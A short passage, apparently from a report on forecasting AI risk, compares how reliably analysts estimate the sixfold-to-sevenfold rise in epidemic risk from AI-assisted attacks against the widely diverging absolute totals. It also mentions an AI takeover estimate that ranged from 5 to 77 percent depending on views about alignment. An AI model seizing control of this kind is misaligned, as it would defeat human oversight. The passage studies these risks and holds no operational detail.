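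Estimates of how much AI multiplies the risk can be more reliable than estimates of the risk itself. Righetti and the reviewers disagreed about the absolute risk, but both estimated that it rises six- or sevenfold with AI. One reason is that, in the model, an attack has the same chance of growing into an epidemic with or without AI, so an error in that figure scales both totals equally and cancels out of the ratio. The reviewers had also read Righetti's analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

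The totals are much less reliable. Righetti's 90 percent range for the annual risk with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, so a regulator who set a limit of 1 percent a year could not tell from it whether the risk exceeded the limit. For takeover, two people using the same three premises reached totals of 5 percent and 77 percent. Averaging these would hide the disagreement about alignment that produced the difference.
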